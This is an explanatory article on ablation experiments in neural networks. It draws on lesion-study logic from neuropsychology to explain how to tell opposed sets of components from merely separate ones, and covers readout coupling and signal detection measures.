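# Testing whether two sets of neural-network components oppose each other or are merely separate

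## Ablation and dissociation: the background

In an ablation experiment, a researcher removes part of a system and measures what changes. Neuroscientists have long reasoned this way about injured brains. Researchers now also run ablation experiments on artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, to find out which components a behaviour depends on. A component is any part a researcher can remove on its own, such as an attention head or a neuron (both explained below).

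Experiments on neural networks often identify two sets of components that support different behaviours. A language model might use one set to recall facts from its training and another to copy facts from the text in front of it. The two sets could be merely separate, like the wipers and the radio in a car, or they could be opposed, so that removing the copying set improves recall. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what a transformer computes, what "removing" a component means, and what neuropsychologists learned about drawing conclusions from brain damage.

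### How a transformer scores the next word

The transformer is the standard architecture for language models. GPT, Gemini and Claude all use it, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then passes that list through a stack of layers. Gaperon, a recent model, has 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers at each position in the text, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

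Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers. Early layers affect later ones through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

A layer has two parts. The first is a group of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head computes a vector for each token it can draw on, averages those vectors with weights that depend on the tokens, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. Because the heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, a researcher can disable one head and leave the others running, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in their review of the method,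 *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. The second part is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream at one position and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, a logit is a sum as well. In the notation of *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), slightly simplified, the logit of a token $w$ is

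$$\text{logit}(w) = x^0 \cdot u_w + \sum_l a^l \cdot u_w + \sum_l m^l \cdot u_w$$

where $x^0$ is the embedding, $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer $l$, and $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for $w$. Researchers call it direct logit attribution when they read off one component's term in this sum, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for finding which components put the right answer into the stream.

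The terms in the sum can be negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for "greets" is 10, that head P contributes +2 and that head Q contributes −1. Removing P's term would lower the logit to 8, while removing Q's would raise it to 11. So removing a component can raise a score, and opposition between components is at least arithmetically possible. But the sum covers only direct contributions. When a researcher disables a head, every later layer receives a different stream and may produce a different output, and a normalisation step before the unembedding rescales the whole stream. An ablation captures all of these effects together, so researchers run one instead of relying on the sum.

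### Three ways to remove a component

A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so an experimenter who "removes" a component has to put something in its place. Three replacements are in common use. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define them as follows, for a component whose output on input $x$ is $A(x)$:

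- Zero ablation replaces $A(x)$ with 0. It answers the question: what happens if the component adds nothing at all?
- Mean ablation replaces $A(x)$ with the component's average output over many inputs. It answers: what happens if the component keeps adding its usual amount but no longer responds to this particular input?
- Resample ablation replaces $A(x)$ with the component's output on another input, drawn at random. It answers: what happens if this component responds to the wrong text while the rest of the model processes the right one?

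A component's output is its average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. The two methods should therefore have similar effects when the average is close to zero, and there is evidence that they do. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), researchers disabled the units most involved in grammatical agreement in seven language models. In five of the models, the average activations were close to zero, and the performance drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

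Zero is not a neutral value for a model, and a replacement value can itself do harm. Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into "deletion", the loss of information that the component carried about the input, and "spoofing", the harm from the replacement value, which may resemble a signal about some other input or conflict with the output of the remaining components. To see how much of the damage from standard methods is spoofing, they compared those methods with the constant replacement value that hurt performance least. Their test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the small model GPT-2 completes with "John". For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. In this test, most of a typical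 component's apparent importance under the standard methods therefore came from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

The choice of ablation method can also determine whether two sets of components look specialised. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a small advantage for components tested on the band of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. However, some of the larger models performed so badly under mean and zero ablation that little difference could have shown up.

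A result in *Through the Looking Glass* bears more directly on opposition. Its experiments kept only the components that seemed to produce a prediction and replaced the outputs of all the others. In one comparison, the prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, 5% when they were means and 3% when they were resampled values. Zeros did best partly because they also removed components that opposed the prediction, so the target's logit could end up higher than in the intact model. An experimenter who saw only the 33% might overestimate how much the remaining components contribute.

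### Dissociation in brain-injured patients

Psychologists had to work out what they could infer from brain damage long before anyone could edit a neural network. In 1930 Karl Lashley described rats that lost the ability to tell bright from dark only after injury to one visual area of the cortex. Destroying that area, or any other of equal size, impaired the same rats' maze habit. Any lesion larger than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed the running of a complex maze, while a simpler maze habit survived lesions of up to 50%.

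The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber took up the problem in 1955, and the philosopher Martin Davies gives a close account of his argument in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell objects apart by sight. If the same damage spares the ability to do so by touch, the result is a single dissociation. Teuber objected that this would not show that the temporal lobes serve vision specifically, because vision might just be the more fragile of the two abilities. He asked for a further lesion, elsewhere in the brain, that impaired touch and spared vision. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

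Patient HM shows why the further lesion matters. After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, he could not commit new events to long-term memory. His short-term memory was intact: he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. Two separate memory systems could explain this, but so could a single system, weakened by the surgery, if forming a lasting memory demands more of it than holding a few digits for a moment. In a 1988 book, the psychologist Tim Shallice called a pattern that arises this way a resource artefact. His *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (1991) again includes resource differences between tasks among the things that can mislead. Chater and Ganis (1991) compare this to walking and running. Many people can walk normally but hardly run, and this is not taken as evidence that the two activities use different legs.

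Then Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington studied patient KF. After a head injury, KF could repeat only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material at a normal level. When Warrington first suggested that such a patient existed, Shallice told her it "was theoretically impossible", because according to the leading theory, information reached long-term memory through the short-term store.

KF's results rule out the explanation based on difficulty. If both tests drew on one resource, and performance on either test never improved as that resource shrank, the patient with more of it left would do at least as well as the other on both tests. But HM did better than KF at repeating digits and worse at learning, so no ranking of the two patients by overall damage fits both results.

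Shallice stated the condition as a comparison between patients on each test. Showing that each patient does better on a different test is not enough, because one ability might hold up under mild damage and collapse under severe damage while another declines steadily. A mildly and a severely injured patient could then show opposite profiles even though the same system was damaged in both.

The memory evidence has held up reasonably well. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, recalls testing a group of amnesic patients with Warrington and finding the same preserved short-term memory. Critics argued that patients like KF were too rare to rely on, or had subtle language problems that earlier studies had missed. Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025), in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, answered with nine more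 people who had impaired memory spans but intact perception, comprehension and production of words. The separation is less clear for patients like HM, since *A cognitive nose?* cites recent work in which damage near the area HM lost also impaired working memory somewhat, though less than long-term memory. Teuber thought a double dissociation gave "conclusive proof" of separate functions. Davies treats it as strong evidence for the best available explanation, and other explanations remain possible.

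### What changes when the patient is a network

The logic of lesion studies applies directly to neural networks. If A and B are sets of components and X and Y are behaviours, a double dissociation means that ablating A harms X and spares Y, while ablating B harms Y and spares X. In 2018, DeepMind borrowed from lesion studies when it deleted single neurons and groups of neurons to see how much a network's performance suffered. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), researchers damaged current language models and compared the resulting errors with the symptoms of people with aphasia, a language disorder.

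However, an experimenter working on a network is in a much better position than one studying patients. Strokes and head injuries do not follow the boundaries that a theorist cares about, and HM and KF were different people, so the argument assumes that their memories worked alike before they were hurt. With a network, a researcher can choose exactly which components to disable, measure the result, restore them and disable others. Both lesions and the healthy comparison come from the same network. The researcher can repeat the test on thousands of inputs and record every neuron while doing so, an ability that *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists first among the advantages of studying artificial networks. To check directly for Lashley's general effect of damage, the researcher can also disable hundreds of randomly chosen sets of the same size and see whether they do as much harm.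 This takes little compute and could not be done with patients.

Redundancy poses a particular problem for ablation in neural networks. Kadem and Zheng review studies in which most attention heads could be removed without a catastrophic loss of performance. If two heads do the same job, disabling either one may change very little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### An early case: the singular and plural units

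One of the neatest double dissociations in a language model comes from an LSTM, a kind of network that processes text one word at a time and that transformers have since largely replaced. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how the network matched verbs to their subjects. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", not with the nearer noun "cars". They counted the network as correct when it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

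The network had 1,300 units in its two hidden layers. Lakretz and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and tested the network on sets of 600 sentences. Two units stood out, because the network failed on singular subjects without unit 988 and on plural subjects without unit 776.

| Sentence type | Intact network | Without unit 988 ("singular") | Without unit 776 ("plural") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, plural noun in between | 87.2% | 54.2% | fell by less than 10%, if at all |
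| Plural subject, singular noun in between | 92.0% | fell by less than 10%, if at all | 48.0% |

Neither general damage nor difficulty can explain this, because removing each unit hurt performance on sentences that removing the other left largely unaffected. The effect was confined to harder sentences. When the verb came soon after its subject, no single unit was essential, and Lakretz and colleagues had to disable ten other units together to clearly reduce performance. They confirmed that result by comparing it with the effects of disabling 1,000 random sets of ten units.

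The published figures give no exact accuracy where the drop was under 10%, so the table would not show whether the network got better at singular subjects once the plural unit was removed. It could have improved, since the intact network got about 13% of those sentences wrong. There is also reason to suspect that it did, because Lakretz and colleagues traced the connections between the two units and concluded that they were "mutually inhibiting", meaning that activity in one tended to suppress the other, which would help the network settle on a single answer. The connections alone cannot establish how removing one unit would affect the sentences that the other handles. To tell whether two sets of components that look separate are unrelated or work against each other, one has to measure the effect of each removal on both behaviours and record gains as carefully as losses.

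## What it means for two sets of components to be opposed

Two sets of components are mutually opposed when removing either one harms its own behaviour and improves the other. Checking this takes four measurements. Suppose a researcher expects set A to support behaviour X and set B to support behaviour Y. The researcher ablates A, measures both behaviours, restores A, and then does the same with B. The results fill a two-by-two effect table:

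| | Change in X | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | own effect of A | cross effect of A |
| Ablate B | cross effect of B | own effect of B |

Each entry compares the ablated network with the intact one. For the top left cell,

$$\Delta_X(A) = R_X(\text{A ablated}) - R_X(\text{intact})$$

where $R_X$ is the readout for X, a number that measures how well the network performs the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the right answer. If a higher readout means better performance, a negative entry means that the ablation harmed the behaviour, a positive entry means that it improved the behaviour, and an entry near zero means that it spared it.

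Published studies do not all follow this convention, so anyone comparing them has to check the direction of the subtraction first. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports drops in accuracy, so its positive numbers mean that ablation hurt performance. Positive numbers mean the same in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026), which reports rises in loss, the negative log-probability of the correct next token. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) subtracts the intact readout from the ablated one, as in the formula above.

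### Six patterns of signs

The signs in the table separate most of the claims a researcher might want to make.

| Claim | A on X | A on Y | B on X | B on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | − | − | − | − |
| Shared substrate | − | − | − | − |
| Single dissociation | − | 0 | − | − |
| Double dissociation | − | 0 | 0 | − |
| One-way opposition | − | + | 0 or − | − |
| Mutual opposition | − | + | + | − |

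Single dissociation and one-way opposition can also run the other way, with A and B swapped.

General damage and a shared substrate produce the same four signs, so distinguishing them requires more than the table. It requires a matched random control, in which randomly drawn components, equal in number and layers to the tested set, are ablated. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found general damage: removing targeted hidden states lowered accuracy on a grammar test, but removing random ones lowered it by almost exactly as much. Li and Subramani found something closer to a shared substrate. They identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered for each of six tasks, in five models. For most tasks, ablating these components did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. But it also harmed the other tasks, and on average, ablating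 a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set. When Li and Subramani built the sets from individual neurons instead, the gap was 29.4 points.

One result in *Causal Head Gating*, by Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), is a single dissociation. They attached an adjustable gate to every attention head in a Llama model and tuned the gates so that the model lost one of two skills, following a written instruction or working out a task from examples, and kept the other. They then tested the model on a task left out of the tuning, turning singular nouns into plurals. Gates tuned to destroy instruction-following cut accuracy from 98% to 0% with instructions, but only from 98% to 92% with examples. Gates tuned to destroy learning from examples cut accuracy to 0% with examples and to 21% with instructions. Only the first intervention came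 close to sparing the other skill. The result still passes Shallice's comparison, so a simple difference in difficulty cannot explain it.

The singular and plural units in the LSTM came close to a double dissociation. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) explains that neuroscientists usually take this pattern to mean that two regions contribute independently. Mutually opposed sets are not independent, because each suppresses the behaviour that the other supports. The published LSTM figures are not enough to distinguish independence from opposition, because they do not show whether removing one set improves the behaviour that the other supports.

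Wang's experiments include an example of one-way opposition. The models saw four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and had to label a fifth pair. Wang identified attention heads that pushed the model towards the right label ("writers") and heads that pushed it away ("cancellers"). In the smallest model, removing the writers lowered the readout by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29 nats. A nat is the unit of log-probability when using natural logarithms. Losing one nat cuts a probability to about 37% of its former value.

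So far this is opposition within a single task. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "functional antagonism" for neurons that help or hinder the same task. Such a result fills only one column of the effect table and doesn't show whether the hindering components help with other tasks. In Wang's case, removing the same cancellers while the model was producing antonyms lowered the logit of the correct word by 1.56, and removing the writers lowered it too. The cancellers therefore support the antonym task and oppose the rule task, while the writers support both.

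### A toy network with and without opposition

A network small enough to solve by hand shows where the signs come from. It has two components, with outputs $a$ and $b$, and two readouts:

$$x = a - w \cdot b \qquad\qquad y = b - w \cdot a$$

The weight $w$ sets how strongly each component subtracts from the other's readout. Let $a = b = 2$, and use zero ablation.

With $w = 0$, the components do not interact. The intact network gives $x = 2$ and $y = 2$. Removing $a$ lowers $x$ to 0 and leaves $y$ at 2. Removing $b$ has the same effect with $x$ and $y$ swapped, so this is a double dissociation.

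With $w = 0.5$, the intact network gives $x = 2 - 1 = 1$ and $y = 1$. Removing $a$ gives $x = 0 - 1 = -1$ and $y = 2 - 0 = 2$. So $x$ changes by −2, and $y$ changes by +1 because $a$ no longer subtracts from it. Removing $b$ changes $x$ by +1 and $y$ by −2, so the opposition is mutual.

Two changes to the equations produce two more patterns. If $a$ subtracts from $y$ but $b$ does not affect $x$, the opposition is one-way. If $w = -0.5$, each component adds to the other's readout, and both behaviours depend on both components.

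| Link between the components | $a$ on $x$ | $a$ on $y$ | $b$ on $x$ | $b$ on $y$ | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Double dissociation |
| Each subtracts from the other's readout | −2 | +1 | +1 | −2 | Mutual opposition |
| Only $a$ subtracts | −2 | +1 | 0 | −2 | One-way opposition |
| Each adds to the other's readout | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | Shared substrate |

In all four networks, {a} is the main support for $x$, {b} is the main support for $y$, and the own effects are the same. The networks differ only in their cross effects. Because the two sets have no member in common, a researcher who measured only overlap would get zero for every network and could not tell them apart.

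Real networks can have links like these. *Inhibitory Cross-Talk Enables Functional Lateralization in Attention-Coupled Latent Memory* (2026) describes a network with two memory banks and compares versions in which the link between them is additive, absent or subtractive. It predicts that an additive link blurs the division of labour between the banks, while a subtractive link sharpens it more than having no link.

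### Membership, component effects and set effects

Two sets of components can share almost nothing without working against each other, although researchers often infer opposition from a lack of overlap. At least three different claims are involved. The first is about which components belong to each set and how many they share. The second is about whether the individual components that do more for X also do more against Y. The third is about the sets as wholes, and is the one tested with the effect table. Each claim can be true when the other two are false, as three small examples show. In each example, a pair such as (−2, 0) gives the effect of an ablation on X and then on Y.

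**Disjoint sets without opposition.** If the toy network has $w = 0$ and 98 added components that do nothing, the sets {a} and {b} are disjoint, and their effects are (−2, 0) and (0, −2), a double dissociation. The correlation between effects on X and effects on Y depends heavily on which components are included. It is about −0.01 across all 100 components but −1 across $a$ and $b$ alone, although neither component works against anything.

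**Opposed effects in a single set.** Suppose that ablating each of three components changes X and Y by (−3, +3), (−2, +2) and (−1, +1). Each component supports X and opposes Y, and the correlation between the two effects is −1. A researcher who selects components by the size of their effect and ignores its sign will put all three in both sets. If the effects add up, ablating either set changes X by −6 and Y by +6. The two sets do not oppose each other, because no component supports Y.

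**Two sets can be opposed even when their individual components are not.** Finally, suppose that X depends on two heads that can each do the other's job, so removing one changes nothing, but removing both has the effect (−3, +2). Y depends on a similar pair, and removing both of those has the effect (+2, −3). A fifth head, with the effect (−1, −1), supports both behaviours and belongs to both sets. Ablating A then gives (−4, +1) and ablating B gives (+1, −4), so the sets oppose each other. Yet they overlap, and the correlation across heads is +1 because four of the five heads show no effect when removed alone.

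All three situations have counterparts in real models. Jiang and Zhang studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of using attention. They picked out two sets of 254 heads each, with only 13 in common. Ablating one set raised the loss on predicting line breaks by 7.50 nats, and ablating the other raised it by 7.49. Two nearly disjoint sets can thus support the same behaviour almost equally.

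Low overlap is weak evidence even of independence. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared the connections that language models use for grammar with those they use for arithmetic. They counted shared connections and tested whether the connections for one task could perform another while the rest of the model processed misleading input. Sets that shared few connections could sometimes perform each other's tasks. In one Llama model, the connections for spelling out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" could also calculate the answer reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few shared connections may account for much of the performance, in which case a simple count understates their importance. The second test is more informative than counting, but it only measures whether a set is sufficient for a task. Even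 if the grammar connections cannot do arithmetic, removing them could make arithmetic better, worse or neither.

A single component can also support one behaviour and oppose another. One of Wang's cancellers works against the right label in the rule task, but removing it makes correct antonyms slightly less likely. Selecting components by the size of their effect can easily mix the two directions. When Wang ranked heads this way, the top 20 for one family of rules included 9 of 14 cancellers and 1 of 27 writers, summed over three models. For the other family, the top 20 included 16 of 27 writers and 1 of 13 cancellers.

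A component's role can even reverse within what looks like one behaviour. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided attention heads into "memory heads", which promote facts from training, and "context heads", which promote claims in the prompt, and proposed that their roles were mutually exclusive. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this by giving a model a false statement about a country's capital and then asking for the capital. Removing one head raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 and lowered that of the true one by 0.08. When a longer and more persuasive passage made the false claim, removing the same head lowered the false answer by 0.17 and raised the true one by 0.09. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way. A claim of opposition therefore has to specify the prompts as well as the behaviours.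 (The two answers also compete for probability on the same prompt, which complicates their use as separate behaviours.)

A researcher also cannot work out the effect of a set by adding up its members' effects. Li, Chen and Tong ranked interventions that each raised the probability of the true answer on their own. The probability was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.12 with the best intervention, 0.24 with the best three and only 0.14 with the best ten. Fakhar and Hilgetag found a similar problem in a tiny network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing either of two neurons from the intact network improved its score. But when they averaged each neuron's contribution over many combinations of removals, they found that a different neuron hindered the network most.

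Ablating A and B together cannot replace the table either. In the model where Wang's writers and cancellers had effects of −0.25 and +0.29, removing both groups changed the readout by almost exactly zero, which on its own would suggest that neither group matters.

### Improvement and lesser harm

A cross effect is positive only if ablating A raises the readout for Y above its level in the intact model. Researchers rightly compare ablations with random controls, but they often report only the difference, which can be positive even when the readout falls. Suppose that ablating A lowers the readout for Y by 0.02, while ablating random components lowers it by 0.10. The difference is +0.08, although ablating A made Y worse. This suggests that Y depends less on A than on typical components, which is evidence of separation but gives no reason to think that A was suppressing Y.

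Jiang and Zhang publish both comparisons, and the difference between them can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Ablating one group of 241 heads harmed prediction of the first words of a text, raising the loss by 0.32 nats. But this increase was 0.16 nats smaller than the increase from ablating random sets of the same size, although the uncertainty interval for that difference just included zero.

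In another case, ablating the "dual" heads, which respond to two kinds of text boundary, improved line-break prediction by 0.87 nats relative to the intact model. The improvement relative to the random control was much larger, at 5.79 nats, mostly because ablating that many random heads did so much damage. The dual heads also helped predict a text's first words, so this is also one-way opposition, at least on the Wikipedia articles used for the test. On a second collection of texts, ablating the dual heads harmed line-break prediction by 0.53 nats more than the random control did.

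A difference from a control also depends on how the researcher draws the control. In a smaller Mamba-2 model, ablating the dual heads appeared to harm line-break prediction by 1.08 nats less than ablating random heads. But the random sets could include heads that specialise in the start of a text, which also matter for line breaks. Once Jiang and Zhang excluded those heads from the draw, ablating the dual heads did 0.11 nats more harm than ablating random heads. A comparison with the intact model does not depend on how the control is drawn.

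The random-ablation control is still needed when a gain is real, because sometimes ablating almost anything improves the result. With the long, persuasive passages in the experiment on capitals, removing the attention or MLP output of nearly any layer made the true answer more likely, so an improvement after ablating one chosen set would have been little evidence of opposition. To support a claim of opposition, a cross effect should be above zero relative to the intact model and larger than the effect of a matched random ablation.

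The table below lists the evidence for each claim. "Negative", "positive" and "near zero" refer to changes from the intact model, and a statistical test must show that these changes are not just noise.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| General damage | All four effects are negative, and matched random ablations do about as much harm |
| Shared substrate | All four effects are negative, and each exceeds the harm from matched random ablations |
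| Single dissociation | One ablation harms its own behaviour and has a near-zero effect on the other; the other ablation harms both |
| Double dissociation | Both own effects are negative and exceed the control; both cross effects are near zero, with enough precision to rule out gains as well as losses |
| One-way opposition | Both own effects are negative and exceed the control; exactly one cross effect is positive and exceeds the control |
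| Mutual opposition | Both own effects are negative, both cross effects are positive, and all four exceed the control |
| Near-disjoint sets | A count of shared components, with the sizes of both sets |
| Below-chance overlap | Significantly fewer shared components than in randomly drawn sets of the same sizes and layers |
| Anti-correlated effects | The effect of each component on both behaviours, across a stated group of components, with some that support X and actually oppose Y |

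## Choosing two behaviours and how to measure them

The signs in an effect table depend on the readouts as well as on the network. Some pairs of readouts are linked so that one must rise when the other falls. Even unrelated components can appear to oppose each other when measured with such a pair.

### How two answers become coupled

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the logit is 2 for the answer that counts as behaviour X and 1 for the answer that counts as behaviour Y. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Removing a component that added 2 to the first logit and nothing to the second changes the logits to 0 and 1, which swaps the probabilities. Behaviour Y appears to improve by 0.46, although its logit did not change.

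| Readout | X, before and after | Y, before and after | Cross effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.27 → 0.73 | +0.46 |
| Log-probability | −0.31 → −1.31 | −1.31 → −0.31 | +1 |
| Logit difference (own answer minus the other) | +1 → −1 | −1 → +1 | +2 |

With the logit difference, arithmetic fixes both cross effects before anyone runs the experiment. The readout for Y is the readout for X with its sign reversed, so for any ablation

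$$\Delta_Y = -\Delta_X$$

When the measures of X and Y always change by equal and opposite amounts, an ablation of A that harms X by 2 improves Y by 2, and an ablation of B that harms Y by 1 improves X by 1. The table will then show mutual opposition whenever ablating each set harms its own behaviour, but it contains only two independent measurements instead of four.

The coupling is weaker when the model can choose from its whole vocabulary. For small changes, lowering the logit of X's answer raises the log-probability of Y's answer by $p_X$ per unit, where $p_X$ is the probability of X's answer. The effect is therefore large when X's answer is likely and negligible when it is very unlikely. Prompts in which a claim in the text contradicts a remembered fact, like those used to find memory heads and context heads, are designed to make both answers likely.

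Logit differences are still useful. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend them for finding the components behind a single behaviour. If a model has to choose between "Mary" and "John", the effect of a head that raises the logits of all names equally cancels out of the difference. This advantage remains with two behaviours, provided that each readout compares its right answer with a wrong answer of its own.

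### Four remedies and their costs

The most effective remedy is to measure each behaviour on prompts where only that behaviour is possible. For recall, the prompt could be "The capital of France is", which contains no answer to copy. For copying, it could be a repeated string of random words, which no remembered fact would help to continue. In the repeated string, removing the recall components cannot free up much probability for the copied word, because the remembered answers had almost none.

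The drawback is that the researcher no longer sees the conflict that may have prompted the question, and components may act differently without it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows why both kinds of prompt are useful. The researchers gave models a false statement, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, followed by the same sentence without its last word. Strengthening certain attention heads made the true answer more common, as if the heads suppressed falsehoods. But when the statement in the prompt was true, the same heads worked against the true answer. The researchers concluded that the heads suppress copying in general.

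A second remedy is to report raw logits beside probabilities. In the example above, the logit of Y's answer stays at 1, which shows that the component did not act on it. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, raw logits have an arbitrary baseline, because adding 1 to every logit does not change the model's output. A component that raises all logits equally would therefore seem to support both behaviours. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary solves that problem, but removing a component can still change the normalisation of the whole stream and so shift logits that the component never wrote to.

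Adding a third answer helps when the prompt has to force a choice. Suppose the third answer, Z, is unrelated to both behaviours and has the same logit as Y's answer.

| | X's answer | Y's answer | Z, the unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, intact | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Probabilities, intact | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Probabilities after removing 2 from X's logit | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Y's probability doubles, but so does Z's, so the gain is not specific to Y. If the component had been suppressing Y, Y's probability would have risen relative to Z's. The logit difference between Y and Z measures this relative change directly and leaves X out. A suitable Z can be hard to find, because it has to be plausible enough to receive some probability and the removed component must not act on it. Adding Z to the list of options may also change how the model processes the question.

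It is useful to have a third category for answers that fit neither behaviour, even when the model isn't offered a third option. Campregher and colleagues counted how often the model gave the true answer, the false one or neither. As they multiplied the attention of the selected heads by increasing factors, true answers first became more common and false ones rarer. Then true answers declined too, because the model became unstable and gave other answers. If the researchers had counted only false answers, this instability would have looked like continued success.

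The last remedy is to check for general damage with a neutral task, unrelated to X and Y. Damage can look like improvement when the model initially favours the wrong answer, a risk that Heimersheim and Nanda describe for logit differences. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 1 and the wrong one a logit of 4. An ablation that halves every logit shrinks the deficit from 3 to 1.5, so the readout rises by 1.5 although the model is no better at the task. On a neutral task that the model normally does well, the same ablation would lower the readout.

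Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*. They disabled small groups of neurons in models that judge from a recording whether the speaker is cognitively healthy or impaired. They also tested the models on identifying the speaker's gender, and disabling the four most influential groups left those answers unchanged. A neutral task requires extra runs, and it is useless if the model cannot get worse at it. In Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic questions in the control task right, so accuracy could not have revealed any damage. Even when one neutral task is unaffected, performance on others may still suffer.

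### Shifts of the decision threshold

Separate prompts do not help if both behaviours come from the same yes-or-no decision. A filter, for example, must block attacks and let harmless messages through. An ablation that makes it less likely to block any message will cause it to block fewer attacks and let more harmless messages through. A researcher who treats these as two behaviours will find that the ablation harmed one and improved the other, even though the filter is no better at telling attacks from harmless messages.

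Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these possibilities. It assumes that the observer reduces each case to a single amount of evidence and answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual definitions. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of case, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. If both kinds of evidence follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

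$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,]$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, the share of attacks that the filter blocks, and $FA$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless messages that it blocks. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.841) = 1$. At a higher $c$, the filter blocks a message only on stronger evidence.

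Suppose that an ablation raises the threshold by half a unit and changes nothing else:

| | Intact | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| False alarms | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Correct rejections (100% minus false alarms) | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| d′ | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 |

Hits fall by 15 points and correct rejections rise by 9, but d′ stays at 2. If ablating another set lowered the threshold by the same amount, the effect table would show mutual opposition. The two sets would push the decision in opposite directions, but both "behaviours" would depend on a single hidden variable, how readily the filter blocks. The table would therefore be no evidence that two separate abilities interfere with each other.

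Language models' thresholds are easy to shift. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. The average c was 0.55 when the prompts prioritised answering and 0.30 when they prioritised refusing, and c was lower under the refusal prompts in every model. The prompts affected d′ much less, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. Interventions inside the network can have similar effects. Dong and colleagues added a fixed pattern to models' internal activity to make them more ready to act, then trained four models to imitate their own altered copies. The threshold moved towards acting in all four, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity.

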